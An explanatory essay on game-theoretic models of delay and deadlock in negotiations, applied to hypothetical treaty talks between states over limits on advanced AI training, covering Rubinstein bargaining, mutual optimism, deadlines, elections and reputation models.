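# Delay and deadlock in international AI negotiations when each side expects the other to concede

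## What delay in a negotiation is and what needs explaining

Delay in a negotiation is the time between when an agreement would first benefit every party and when the parties sign one. Deadlock is delay with no visible end. Both occur in strikes, lawsuits, trade rounds and peace talks, and economists have written about them since at least the 1930s. Governments now negotiate about artificial intelligence too. Many discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, which first took place in May 2024. In talks like these, two governments may both stand to gain from a deal and still not sign it, because each believes that waiting favors it and that the other will eventually concede.

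Such waiting is puzzling because it is wasteful. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) gives the example of Princeton University, which spent more than $40 million defending a lawsuit by the Robertson family before the two sides settled in 2008. Had they foreseen the terms, they could have agreed to them at the start and saved the money. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) makes the same observation about armed conflict: both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, so both would do better to agree on the eventual outcome without fighting. Fearon concluded that an explanation of war must show why the two governments could not find a bargain that both preferred, and that showing why war looked attractive to one of them explains little. By the same standard, an explanation of delay in an AI treaty must show why the two sides do not sign today what they would sign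 in three years. A government's dislike of the draft, or its hope for a better one, is not enough to explain this.

Some delay is sensible, though. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz points to models in which the gains from agreement change over time, so the parties benefit from waiting until the total gains are larger. If a reliable way of inspecting data centres is a year off, a treaty signed now may be worth less to everyone than one signed in a year. A long negotiation alone is therefore not evidence that anyone has miscalculated.

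### The benchmark: agreement on the first day

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating a joint limit on the training of the largest AI systems, and each expects to lead the field in two years. The *surplus* is their combined gain from an agreement compared with having none, which might include money saved and fewer accidents. The *disagreement outcome* is what each gets while there is no agreement, in this case an unrestricted race. *Bargaining power* is a party's ability to obtain a larger share of the surplus. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the value today of one unit received one period later. If δ is 0.9, delaying a gain by one period reduces its value today by a tenth.

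In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the bargaining model that most later ones start from. Two parties divide a surplus of 1. A makes an offer. If B refuses, a period passes and B makes an offer. They continue to alternate after each refusal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both know the rules and each other's patience.

Let x be the share that a party can secure when its turn to propose comes. If B refuses A's opening offer, B becomes the proposer and secures x one period later, which is worth δx today. So A need only offer B δx, and keeps 1 − δx for itself. But A is now the proposer, so what it keeps must equal x:

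x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, A gets about 0.526 as first proposer and B gets 0.474. B accepts at once because A's offer is worth as much as anything B could get by holding out. The split changes a good deal when one party is more patient than the other. If A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.9, A's share as first proposer rises to (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.69. B gets less, but it still agrees on the first day because it has nothing to gain by waiting.

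This benchmark is fragile when the parties' actions during the talks affect their payoffs. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) replaced the fixed payoff in each period without agreement with a game between the parties, and found that the model can then have several equilibria. States without an AI treaty are in that position, because they build data centres and restrict chip exports while they talk, and those choices change how they fare without an agreement. Rubinstein's single prediction is best taken as a reference point. When talks drag on, some assumption behind it has failed, and the task is to identify which one.

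### Two states that each expect to lead

In later models, chance usually determines who makes each offer, and a party's bargaining power is its probability of making the next one. Real negotiations can work in a similar way. Yildiz gives the example of the Israeli-Palestinian talks, where one side has in effect made an offer when the American mediator proposes something close to what that side would have offered. In the AI example, the state that leads in two years makes the offer.

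Now suppose A and B each put their own chance of leading at 0.8, and the leader will make the last offer and take the whole surplus. If δ is 0.9 a year, two years' delay leaves 0.81 of the value, so each side expects 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.65, from waiting. Together they want about 1.30 out of a surplus of 1, so no division today can satisfy both.

*Optimism*, written y, is the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than one, here 0.6. In this two-date setting, the parties fail to agree today whenever y exceeds (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the discount factor for the whole wait. If δ is 0.81, the threshold is about 0.23, so two states that each put their chances at 62% would wait. Ali (2006) uses an extreme version, in which each party is certain of making the final offer and delay follows as soon as δ exceeds one half. In Fearon's version, the prize is worth $100 and war costs each side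 $20. If both sides are sure of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of the prize can give both that much. If both thought the odds even, each would value fighting at $30 and would do at least as well under any division that gave it $30 or more.

The arithmetic does not fully explain deadlock, though many informal accounts stop there. It depends heavily on there being only two dates. Yildiz proved in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that parties who stay optimistic for long enough agree immediately. The arithmetic also leaves out what A and B believe about each other.

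### What each side knows about the other's beliefs

"Both sides expect to lead" can describe quite different situations, and much of the confusion about delay comes from treating them as the same. A party's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before the negotiation supplies new evidence. Under a *common prior*, all parties start from the same probabilities and later differ only because one has information that another lacks.

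Suppose that A and B both began at even odds. Then A completed a secret training run with excellent results, while B secretly acquired a large stock of chips. Each now puts its own chances at 0.8. They share a prior but hold different *private information*. This does not by itself explain deadlock, because A, on learning that B is at 0.8, should conclude that B has seen something and lower its own estimate. Robert Aumann made this point precisely in 1976. His result, as Lehrer and Samet state it in *Agreeing to agree*, is that agents with a common prior cannot have common knowledge of their updated probabilities for an event if those probabilities differ. (A fact is *common knowledge* when each party knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.) Full disclosure would therefore remove the disagreement, so something must prevent disclosure. Fearon argues that each side gains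 by exaggerating its strength, which makes honest claims hard to believe, and that revealing a real advantage may expose it to attack. An AI laboratory's secret method would be an obvious example of such an advantage.

A and B may instead have seen exactly the same evidence and read it differently. A's analysts think that computing power will decide the race, while B's think that engineers and the speed at which industry adopts the technology will decide it. Each government has read the other's strategy papers, so each knows the other's estimate and thinks it mistaken. Their priors differ, and the difference is common knowledge. A gives B a 0.2 chance of leading and B gives itself 0.8; the gap of 0.6 is again y. Yildiz notes that each party then regards the other as the optimist and itself as objective. Neither learns anything from the other's confidence, because it already knew about it.

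The priors may also differ without either side knowing by how much. A may think that B's leaders privately expect to fall behind and will soon concede, when in fact they are as confident as A. A then has a mistaken *second-order belief*, a belief about what the other party believes. Yildiz observes that beliefs that are not common knowledge become private information themselves. A party then has reason to build a reputation for unshakeable confidence, and its opponent has reason to test that reputation.

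In his survey, Yildiz says that theorists assume the difference is common knowledge in order to study differing priors without the complications of private information, though he grants that the assumption is hard to verify. He also cites his work with Jonathan Weinstein, which shows that small departures from common knowledge, in the parties' beliefs about each other's beliefs, can overturn the benchmark entirely. For any date and any division of the surplus, they can construct a situation in which the parties *almost* have common knowledge that they are playing Rubinstein's game, yet wait until that date and settle on that division.

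Scholars dispute whether rational governments can hold differing priors. Fearon, following John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so if the complexity of the world leads two general staffs to different forecasts, their reasoning is limited. Yildiz replies that future bargaining power usually depends on a one-off event, with no past frequencies from which to estimate its probability. In political science, Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, accepted that models with differing priors are mathematically consistent but rejected Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's argument that they are needed. Smith and Stam (2006) defended their model, in which two nations disagree from the outset about which would eventually prevail. Yildiz's argument is the stronger one for a race to build advanced AI, because nobody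 has a sample of earlier races from which to calculate the odds, and well-informed people who read the same papers disagree about the outcome.

Fey and Ramsay (2007) raised a stronger objection in *Mutual Optimism and War*. They considered situations in which both sides know that war is wasteful, war occurs only if both prefer it to a settlement, and everyone can see it coming. They proved that mutual optimism cannot cause war in equilibrium under these conditions, roughly because each side's willingness to fight reveals what it knows. Treaty talks differ because deadlock does not require both sides to prefer it. Either government can prevent an agreement by not signing, so the theorem does not rule out deadlock over AI caused by optimism. The reasoning still partly applies, because a rival's prolonged refusal to sign is evidence about what the rival expects, and a careful government would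 use it.

These situations should leave different evidence in an archive. Yildiz points out that in models with openly differing beliefs, delay is certain and both parties foresee it. With private information, delay is only possible, and some types of opponent would settle at once. If each side knew the other was optimistic, the papers should show that officials on both sides predicted the long wait. If not, the papers should show officials trying to find out what the other side would accept, and some surprise at the answer.

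### Other reasons for delay and the records they leave

Optimism is one of several causes that produce the same delay in a negotiation. It is easy to blame afterward because negotiators who fail usually did hope for more than they got.

**No surplus for one party.** One government may be better off with no agreement than with any the other could accept. Fearon doubts that this arises often between states facing war, since war is costly to both and they can usually divide an issue or pay compensation. But unrestricted AI development is not a war, and a state that values its freedom of action more than anything the other can offer would have good reason to refuse. Such a state can be expected to reject generous drafts as well as harsh ones, and its internal papers should show that it prefers the status quo to every realistic treaty. An overconfident state may behave the same way for a time.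 A setback in the race would help distinguish the two, because it should soften a government that was counting on its lead and matter much less to one that never wanted limits.

**Weak verification.** Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled states that first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then decide, continuously, whether to honour it. A deal that gives a state z per year holds only if

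r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)],

where r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, Δ the time the other side needs to detect and answer a violation, a the yearly gain from cheating undetected, and c the yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed. Take r = 0.1 and z = c = 0.5. If cheating yields 5 a year, the deal survives a detection lag of two years. If it yields 20, the lag must be under six months. A technology in which a short secret lead is worth a great deal therefore needs fast detection.

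States that expect no deal to hold have no reason to bargain seriously. They may stay away, or sign something they do not intend to observe. The record would then contain few detailed proposals on limits and much argument about inspection. Progress would follow new means of monitoring, as it did when satellites made some arms treaties feasible. Fearon warns that this creates a selection effect, because the serious negotiations that historians can study are mostly those where verification looked solvable. Bargaining problems will therefore seem more prominent in the archives than they are among all the agreements that states might have made.

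**Inability to commit.** A and B might agree that B will lead in two years and still fail to sign. A wants limits that will bind B then, and B promises to respect them, but both know that B will be strong enough to reopen the terms. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, designed an experiment around a model with such shifts in bargaining strength. In that model, a longer future together makes the outcome less efficient because it worsens the commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as the larger of Fearon's two dangers in the period before one state builds a superintelligent system. If commitment is the obstacle, the disputes would be about guarantees, such as irreversible steps, payment in advance or penalties for withdrawal. The clearest sign of this problem is that talks stall even though both sides have the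 same forecast, because on the optimism account they should then sign.

**Domestic ratification.** In 1988 Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and also with legislatures, ministries and interest groups at home. A deal is possible only if it lies in both countries' *win-sets*, the range of agreements that each could ratify. Negotiators may therefore understand each other perfectly and still be unable to get a deal ratified. Fearon adds that each new offer takes a lot of effort because agencies must first agree on it, which would explain why states often hold one position for months and then jump to another. Evidence for this explanation would include provisional texts that governments overruled, signed treaties that no legislature approved, and positions that shifted after elections or changes of minister.

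**Linkage to other disputes.** A government may hold off signing an AI agreement to gain something on tariffs or arms sales. Linkage can also help the parties agree, since a concession elsewhere may compensate the side that gives up more, and Fearon counts it among the reasons why issues are seldom truly indivisible. If linkage is causing the delay, talks break off and resume with events in the other dispute, while the AI text hardly changes.

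There is also a way for two sides to wait without any error or any difference of opinion. Fearon represents the bargaining over his two deals as a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side bears the cost of waiting in the hope that the other yields first. Neither knows when the other will give in, but each knows the odds exactly. If x is a state's share under the deal it prefers and y its share under the other deal (y here is a share, not optimism), and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, the expected wait, unless one side concedes at the outset, is

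(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, costs of 0.1 each and a discount rate r of 0.1, the expected delay is two years. If r is halved, meaning that both states care more about the future, the expected delay rises to four years. For this reason alone, an AI treaty meant to last for decades would be worth holding out over. The signs of such a delay would be two rival packages that hardly change and officials on each side who understand the other's position well.

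Any of these causes may operate together with optimism, and a single document is rarely enough to establish which mattered most. For each cause, it helps to ask whether both governments would have signed if they had held the same forecast and had known it.

### Three questions about beliefs

For any stalled negotiation between A and B, then, the evidence has to answer three things:

- What did A expect?
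- What did A think B expected?
- What did B in fact expect?

The same questions apply with A and B swapped. In the running example, a state that puts its chance of leading at 0.8 will accept no less than 0.65 today, and a state that puts it at 0.3 will accept about 0.24. The results for each combination are as follows.

| A's estimate of its own chance | What A thinks B's estimate is | B's actual estimate | Consequence |
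|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No division satisfies both, and A knows it |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | A offers B a small share and waits for an acceptance that will not come |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | An acceptable division exists, but A believes that there is none |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | An acceptable division exists and A knows it; if the talks still stall, beliefs about the lead are probably not the reason |

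Only the top row matches the models in which optimism is common knowledge, and only if B also judges A correctly. In the middle rows, A misjudges how confident B is. To correct the mistake, A would have to learn in one case that B is more confident than A supposed, and in the other that B is less confident.

Public statements are poor evidence on all three questions, because a government that hopes for concessions will claim to be confident even when it isn't. Internal forecasts, intelligence assessments of the other side, instructions to negotiators and confidential surveys are better, if they date from before the outcome. The second question is the hardest to answer from these sources, because officials write down what they expect far more often than what they think their counterparts expect.

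## Models in which both sides are openly optimistic

The example of two states that each expect to lead had only two dates, today and a final one at which the leader takes the whole surplus. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, use the same arithmetic to explain why negotiators so often settle just before a deadline. In their example, each side gives itself a 3/4 chance of dictating the terms at the final date, so no division today satisfies both if δ exceeds 2/3. If δ is 0.9, each side rejects any share below 0.675.

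### A longer game

Now suppose there are several dates before the deadline. At each date, one side is picked at random to make an offer, and a refusal delays any agreement by one period. Each side thinks it has a 3/4 chance of being picked at every date, so optimism y is 0.5. The discount factor δ is 0.9. Let S be the sum of the shares the two sides expect at the start of a date, each by its own estimate. If they agreed about the odds, S would be 1.

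To the two sides together, refusing today is worth δ times the next S. If that product exceeds 1, no offer can satisfy both. They wait, and today's S equals the product. If it is below 1, they agree. As in Rubinstein's game, the proposer offers the other side only what waiting would bring it. Its gain from being the one to propose is therefore 1 − δ × next S. Since the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 1 + y, they count this gain 1 + y times between them:

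S = δ × next S + (1 + y)(1 − δ × next S) = 1 + y − yδ × next S.

After the last date there is nothing left to expect, so S at that date is 1.5. Working backward gives the following values.

| Periods left after this one | δ × next S | What the sides do | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Agree; the proposer takes everything | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.35 | Wait | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.215 | Wait | 1.215 |
| 3 | 1.0935 | Wait | 1.0935 |
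| 4 | 0.984 | Agree | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.907 | Agree | 1.046 |
| 6 | 0.942 | Agree | 1.029 |

In a game with four dates, the sides hold out for three periods and lose 27% of the surplus. If the deadline is one period later, they sign on the first date, and the proposer gets about 0.508 of the surplus to the other side's 0.492. They also sign on the first date in any longer game.

The last date is worth waiting for only when it is near. Each further period takes a tenth off what the sides hope to get there, and from four periods away their combined hopes of 1.5 have shrunk to 0.98, which a treaty today can satisfy. The sides also don't wait for the date at which they expect to agree, because the right to make the offer then is worth very little. A and B will each insist on 0.492 at that date, so the proposer gains only about 0.016 from making the offer. A may be confident that it will be the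 proposer, but it will not give up a tenth of the surplus for a chance at 0.016. The more confident B is, the more A has to leave it, and the less A gains from being the proposer.

Yildiz proved in 2003 that this holds generally. Suppose the sides expect to agree at some date, and that S at the following date lies between 1 and 1/δ. The proposer's gain is then at most 1 − δ, so S at the date of agreement lies between 1 and 2 − δ, which is never more than 1/δ. With δ at 0.9, S stays between 1 and 1.1, and the sides would refuse to agree only if it were more than 1.11. The same reasoning applies to the date before, and so on back to the first day. Two sides who remain optimistic for long enough therefore agree at once, however optimistic they are. This result is his *immediate agreement theorem*. If there is no last date, they would agree at any date. Their optimism need not last very long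 for the result to hold. With δ at 0.9, the sides never hold out for more than six periods, even if each is certain that it will make every offer.

A sudden fall in optimism can cause delay. Yildiz also proved that the sides agree immediately if y never drops by more than (1 − δ)/δ from one date to the next, here about 0.11, again provided that this holds for long enough. A deadline is the extreme case. Neither side expects to make any offer after it, so y is −1 in the formula. In the worked game, y therefore falls from 0.5 to −1 in a single step, and the sides delay only in the few periods before that step.

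The theorem concerns hopes about a share in a future agreement, and it can fail when the sides hope to do well without one. Suppose A thinks that from the next period on it could walk away with 0.6 and leave B nothing, while B thinks the reverse. Each then wants at least 0.54 today, or 1.08 between them, so they do not sign however many dates remain. B's confidence no longer restrains A, because A does not need B's consent to walk away. This distinction seems to matter a great deal for AI. Two governments could say the same things in public about the race, yet one that hopes its lead will bring it better treaty terms should, by the theorem, sign now, while one that hopes its lead will make a treaty unnecessary may never sign.

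Yildiz also found that the sides agree on the first day, even in a short game, if they differ only about how likely the talks are to collapse. A collapse ends the bargaining, so a side that predicted it correctly cannot then demand better terms.

### Waiting to persuade

The theorem assumes that the sides learn nothing from earlier offers about later ones. But governments revise their views as laboratories publish results and chip factories open. In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz let both sides learn as they played the same game and found that long delays return.

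Beliefs in this model follow a simple rule. If A has made m of the first t offers, then side i puts the chance that A makes any given later offer at

(mᵢ + m)/(t + n).

Each side i starts the talks as if it had already watched n offers and remembered mᵢ of them as A's. A larger n means firmer starting views. If n = 10, and A remembers 8 and B remembers 2, then A puts its own chance at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.2 and its own at 0.8, and optimism is 0.6. If A then makes the first three offers, its estimate of its own chance rises only from 0.8 to 0.85, while B's estimate of A's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.38.

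Each side expects to persuade the other, and neither expects to change its own mind on average. Over ten rounds, A expects to make eight offers, after which B would put A's chance of making the next offer at (2 + 8)/20, or 0.5. B expects A to make only two, after which A would put its own chance at (8 + 2)/20, also 0.5. Each therefore has a reason to wait, though both know that waiting shrinks the surplus.

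In this example, optimism after t rounds is 6/(t + 10). It falls at the same rate whoever makes the offers, so both sides can calculate it in advance. Yildiz showed that there is therefore a single settlement date, before which the sides never agree and on which they always do. They know the date from the beginning but not the terms, because the terms depend on how often each side will have had the upper hand by then. This is one explanation for why governments do not sign today what they will sign in three years, since each expects a different treaty. The date is fixed if both sides start with equally firm views; otherwise it may depend on events.

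The sides settle while they still disagree about the odds, because learning has become too slow for either to think it worth waiting longer for the other to change its mind. In his later survey, where he corrected an algebraic mistake in the earlier bounds, Yildiz placed the settlement between the point where optimism falls by 2(1 − δ)/δ per round and the point where it falls by only (1 − δ)/δ. With δ at 0.99, these are about 7 and 14 rounds in the example, and solving the example directly gives 11. By then the sides have lost about a tenth of the surplus. Their optimism is still 0.29, and it would take more than 580 rounds to fall to a level too low to cause delay in any version of the game.

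Patience and firmness move the date in different directions:

- With δ at 0.9, the sides in the example sign on the first day, because a tenth of the surplus per round is too much to pay for the other's education.
- With δ at 0.999, they wait between about 44 and 67 rounds, though this costs them only 4 to 7% of the surplus. As patience increases further, the wait grows without limit and the share lost goes to zero.
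- With δ at 0.99 and starting views ten times as firm (n = 100, with A remembering 80 and B remembering 20), they sign on the first day. Optimism is still 0.6, but neither side can hope to persuade the other in a reasonable time.

Two dogmatic governments would therefore sign sooner than two open-minded ones with the same forecasts. In a related model by John Thanassoulis, which Yildiz reviews, a seller hopes that a second buyer will appear. As none does, the seller and the buyer both lower their estimates of the chance that one will, until they can settle. But if the seller starts out almost certain that a second buyer will appear, it may learn so slowly that the buyer gives in.

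The learning model probably fits open-ended AI talks better, since new evidence about who is ahead arrives every few months. If it is right, historians should find that each government's papers name events, such as the next generation of models, that its officials expected to change the other side's mind.

The survey also gives the largest losses in these models, which are about half the surplus under a deadline and about 17% under learning. To lose half under a deadline, each side must be nearly certain of having the upper hand at the last date, and that date must be about as far away as they are willing to wait. With δ at 0.9, this means a wait of six periods and a loss of 47%. If each side puts its chance of having the upper hand at 3/4, the loss cannot exceed a third. The figure for learning likewise requires y to start near 1, with views that change quickly but not so quickly that optimism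 vanishes almost at once. That figure is also imprecise, because when offers are frequent, Yildiz's bounds on the settlement date put the worst case between 12% and 22%.

### Deadlines, elections and durable power

Waiting for a deadline is wasteful even by the sides' own estimates. In the four-date game, each side expects 0.75 × 0.729, or about 0.55, from holding out to the end. Both would prefer to agree that whoever is picked at the second date takes everything, because each would then expect 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. In the model, they cannot agree to this in advance because they can only offer each other fixed divisions.

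Simsek and Yildiz found a weakness in the explanation of deadlines. The 2003 model assumes that having the upper hand today has no bearing on who has it tomorrow. Under that assumption, the delay disappears if the date of the deadline is uncertain and offers are frequent. But real deadlines are often uncertain and still produce last-minute deals. On July 31, 2011, American party leaders agreed to raise the federal debt limit days before the Treasury expected to run out of money, although nobody could predict exactly when it would.

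They therefore built a model in which the balance of power between the two sides, which both can see, stays the same until some large event changes it. The sides agree on how often such events happen, but each expects them to shift the balance in its own favor. If there is no deadline and the balance always remains equally easy to change, the sides sign at once. They delay when they expect the current balance to suddenly matter more on some future date, either because a deadline is close or because the balance will be harder to change afterward. The balance on that date will largely determine the terms, and until then each side can hope that it will be favorable.

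The length of the delay depends heavily on how firm the deadline is. Suppose the sides discount the future at 10% a year, events change the balance between them every two years on average, and y is 0.5. If the deadline is a fixed day, the formula in Simsek and Yildiz implies that the sides refuse to sign for about 3.4 years beforehand. If the deadline instead arrives at a random time from that day onward, after one year on average, they refuse for about 1.4 years. If it takes two and a half years or more on average, there is no delay. Nobody knows when it would be too late for a treaty on advanced AI, so that deadline should cause little delay by itself.

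Elections are similar because a vote can change the balance and then fix it for years. Simsek and Yildiz give the example of House Republicans who were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999, after President Clinton had vetoed their proposal. They hoped to win the presidency, and after doing so they passed a large tax cut in 2001. Assume again that y is 0.5 and the discount rate is 10%, and that only the election can change the balance. If it is certain to do so, the sides stop agreeing about four years before the vote and can lose up to a third of the surplus. If there is an even chance that the incumbent survives and nothing changes, the wait is about 2.2 years and the loss is at most a fifth. Delay should therefore be worse when the incumbent cannot stand again, which Simsek and Yildiz call the *lame duck effect*.

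They also found that when an election is coming, the sides wait longer to agree if delay is more damaging. The loser of the vote would be hurt more by holding out, so it has to accept more of the winner's terms. This makes winning more valuable and gives both sides more reason to wait for the vote. When the sides face a sufficiently firm deadline instead, more damaging delay shortens the wait. Public pressure on governments to "do something" about AI might therefore hasten a treaty or postpone it until after the next election, depending on whether the sides are waiting for a deadline or an election.

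The evidence for the election effect comes from counting important laws. Among the 33 US Congresses from 1947 to 2012, those that sat in the two years before a presidential election passed about 25% fewer important laws than those that sat in the two years after one. The lame duck effect is also in the predicted direction. Congresses in the last two years of a presidency's second term passed 37% fewer important laws than those in the first two years of its first term, while Congresses in years three and four passed only 14% fewer than those in years five and six. Simsek and Yildiz report that these differences are not statistically significant. The counts also don't measure what either party expected. A president's allies may pass their main bills first, or the parties may avoid a deal because it would influence the vote. The 25% gap is consistent with optimism but gives little reason to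 prefer it to these explanations.

A last-minute agreement is also weak evidence of optimism, because other theories can explain it. Simsek and Yildiz list several rival theories of this deadline effect. Kathryn Spier derived it from private information in lawsuits, and a war of attrition can also produce it. Ching-to Albert Ma and Michael Manove showed that negotiators who lose nothing by waiting will hold back to make the final offer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what the negotiators expected while they waited.

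### More parties and a changing surplus

With three or more parties, even steady optimism can cause delay. In *Waiting to settle*, Ali (2006) extended the model to talks in which every party must consent. The formula for S is the same, but y can now exceed 1 because three or more estimates can have a larger sum than two estimates can. A rise in the next S lowers the current S by yδ times as much. This factor is always below 1 with two parties, so disturbances die out as one works backward from the end, but with more parties it can exceed 1, and disturbances then grow until the parties refuse again.

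If three states each put their chance of proposing at 3/4, y is 1.25, and with δ at 0.9 the factor is 1.125, which is high enough to cause delay. Counting back from the last date, the parties refuse in the seven periods before it and agree at each of the ten dates before those. At still earlier dates refusal returns, and at every second date they prefer to wait one more period. Ali describes such patterns as stalemates broken by ripe moments for agreement. A ripe moment comes when the proposer can take a large share, and the parties refuse just before it because each hopes to be that proposer. If optimism is moderate enough to keep the factor below 1, the parties agree at once in every sufficiently long game.

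The loss from delay depends on the time between offers. Ali found that delay can destroy over half the surplus, and even 90%, when offers are far apart, but that delay almost vanishes when offers are frequent. A conference that considers a text once a year is therefore more exposed to this loss than diplomats who can exchange drafts every week. Ali also found that majority rule can be more efficient than unanimity when parties are optimistic. This is relevant to international talks that run by consensus, though states rarely accept being outvoted on their own weapons.

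Optimism can even shorten a wait when outsiders benefit from a deal. In a model by Alberto Galasso that Yildiz reviews, a firm will build a factory in one of two neighboring cities, and each city gains something if the factory goes next door. A city may refuse the firm's terms, hoping to benefit from its neighbor's factory without paying for it. If that benefit is large enough, a city that is confident the firm will approach it again has less reason to refuse, because it does not expect the factory to go next door. States are in a comparable position if they would gain from limits on another country's AI without accepting any themselves.

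Some treaties also become more valuable with time. *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Ortner, 2012) models two sides bargaining over a surplus whose size changes by chance. Suppose that an AI treaty is worth 0.65 today and will be worth 1 once inspectors can monitor data centres reliably, which has a 20% chance of happening in each period. With δ at 0.9, waiting is worth 0.643, so the two sides together would do slightly better to sign now. But if each is certain that it will make the next offer, the amounts they expect from waiting add up to 0.677, which is more than the treaty is worth today, and they do not sign. In Ortner's model, the parties may wait too long, but they never sign too early.

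In this example, optimism multiplies the value that the sides place on waiting by 2/(1 + δ), an increase of only about 5%. Ortner showed that the inefficiency disappears as offers become frequent. Two governments that can exchange proposals at any time would therefore need some other reason to delay for years. If they waited a long time for better verification, most of that wait would be sensible.

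### What the sides must know about each other

All these authors assume that each side's estimates are common knowledge, but some of their results depend on this more than others. The result that agreement is delayed until a fixed deadline hardly depends on it. A side can always refuse and wait for the last date, whatever it thinks the other believes, so two estimates of 3/4 are enough to prevent an early agreement. This holds as long as neither side treats the other's refusal as evidence about its own chances. Common knowledge adds only that both sides foresee the delay.

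Immediate agreement depends heavily on each side knowing what the other believes. In the five-date game, A can make an acceptable offer on the first day because it knows how much B will insist on. Yildiz gives an example in which A lacks this knowledge. A is certain that it will make every offer. B may be resigned, meaning it agrees with A and will accept anything, or confident, meaning it is certain that it will make the next offer itself. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, a confident B would settle for 0.09 today. If A thinks it more than 91% likely that B is resigned, A offers nothing and a confident B refuses, even though A would have offered 0.09 had it known B was confident.

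A side also gets a better deal when the other side knows it is confident, so a government would want a reputation for confidence. In the worked example with no deadline, a side that puts its chance at 3/4 expects about 0.52 of the surplus. If its estimate were instead 1, and the other side knew this, it would expect about 0.60 and the other side would expect less.

The fixed settlement date in *Waiting to Persuade* also depends on beliefs being common knowledge, because both sides calculate the date from each other's starting views. Yildiz expected private beliefs to lengthen the delay but did not prove it. Ali, who called the assumption "not innocuous", also thought private information would probably add to delay, but left uncertainty about others' beliefs to later research. Ortner, too, assumes that the difference in beliefs is common knowledge.

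Knowing how both sides expect the balance of power to change may not be enough to predict the terms of an agreement. In an example by Simsek and Yildiz, power is evenly divided and both sides are certain that it will stay that way. But each expects the other to become convinced soon that A is about to gain all the power. With δ at 0.9, they agree at once, and A gets about 87% of the surplus on average. An analyst who asked each government only about the future balance of power would have predicted an even split.

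## Models in which neither side knows what the other expects

A government rarely knows how long its counterpart is prepared to hold out. The other delegation may have orders to settle by spring, or it may answer to a leader who would rather have no treaty than accept the current draft, and it will behave the same way in both cases. A second family of models assumes this kind of uncertainty. In most of them the two sides share a prior, so neither is wrong on average. Each side waits because it hopes to learn how long the other will hold out, which the other has reason to hide.

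### Pretending to be a government that never yields

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) added to Rubinstein's game a small chance that a party is stubborn. A stubborn party always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. Abreu and Gul call such parties irrational, but a government could act this way for ordinary reasons, for example because its legislature has forbidden it to accept less. Any other party is flexible and would take the worse deal if it had to, but it can hide this by repeating its demand.

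Suppose A and B each demand 60% of the surplus from an AI treaty, so one of them must settle for 40% if they are to agree. A government that offers to split the difference reveals that it is flexible, because a stubborn one would never make that offer. If the other side may still be stubborn and offers are frequent, the flexible side then gives in almost at once. Roger Myerson proved this for the case where only one side might be stubborn, and Abreu and Gul extended his reasoning to both. Offering a compromise is therefore as bad for a government as yielding, and the talks become a war of attrition.

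The rate at which each side yields depends on what the other needs in order to keep waiting. Say that waiting costs 5% a month. If B yields now, it gets 0.4. If it waits another month, it loses 5% of that, or 0.02. In return, A may yield during the month, which would give B 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. The two balance if A yields with probability 0.02/0.2, or 10% a month. If A were less likely to yield, B would give in immediately, and A would then have no reason to yield at all. If A were more likely to yield, B would simply wait, and A would do better to give in on the first day. In general,

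rate at which A yields = r_B × (1 − d_A) / (d_A + d_B − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the two demands and r_B is B's rate of loss from waiting.

B also yields at a rate of 10% a month, so one side yields after five months on average. Each side expects only 0.4 of the surplus, because waiting is worth the same to it as yielding at once. Together they lose a fifth of the surplus, ignoring the small chance that a side never yields. An even split on the first day would have given them 0.5 each. If both demand 80% instead, each yields at only 1.7% a month, one side yields after 30 months on average, and together they lose 60% of the surplus. When the sides are alike, they always lose at least the amount by which their demands exceed the surplus.

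While nobody yields, each side grows more convinced that the other is stubborn. If each starts with a 5% belief that the other is stubborn, that probability reaches 14% after ten months, 37% after twenty and 100% after thirty, by which time every flexible government has yielded. Abreu and Gul proved that both sides must reach certainty at the same moment, and this determines which side is weaker. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is stubborn, while B still puts A at 5%. A would become certain that B is stubborn after 16 months, but B would need 30 months to become certain about A. For both to reach certainty together, A has to yield on the first day with probability 75%. B's reputation then raises its expected share of the surplus by 0.15, to 0.55, while A still expects 0.4. Only the remaining twentieth is lost.

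A side also strengthens its position by demanding less. If each side has a 5% chance of being stubborn and A demands 55% instead of 60%, B has a 28% chance of yielding on the first day, and A's expected share rises from 40% to about 44%.

As the chance that either side is stubborn approaches zero, the delay disappears unless the two sides are exactly balanced, though the chance may have to be very small before this happens. Suppose each month of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for A and 5.5% for B, and both demand 60%. If each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the probability that B yields on the first day is only about 34%. If the chance is one in a million, that probability is still only about 71%. This limiting result is therefore a poor guide to how long two governments of nearly equal patience will wait.

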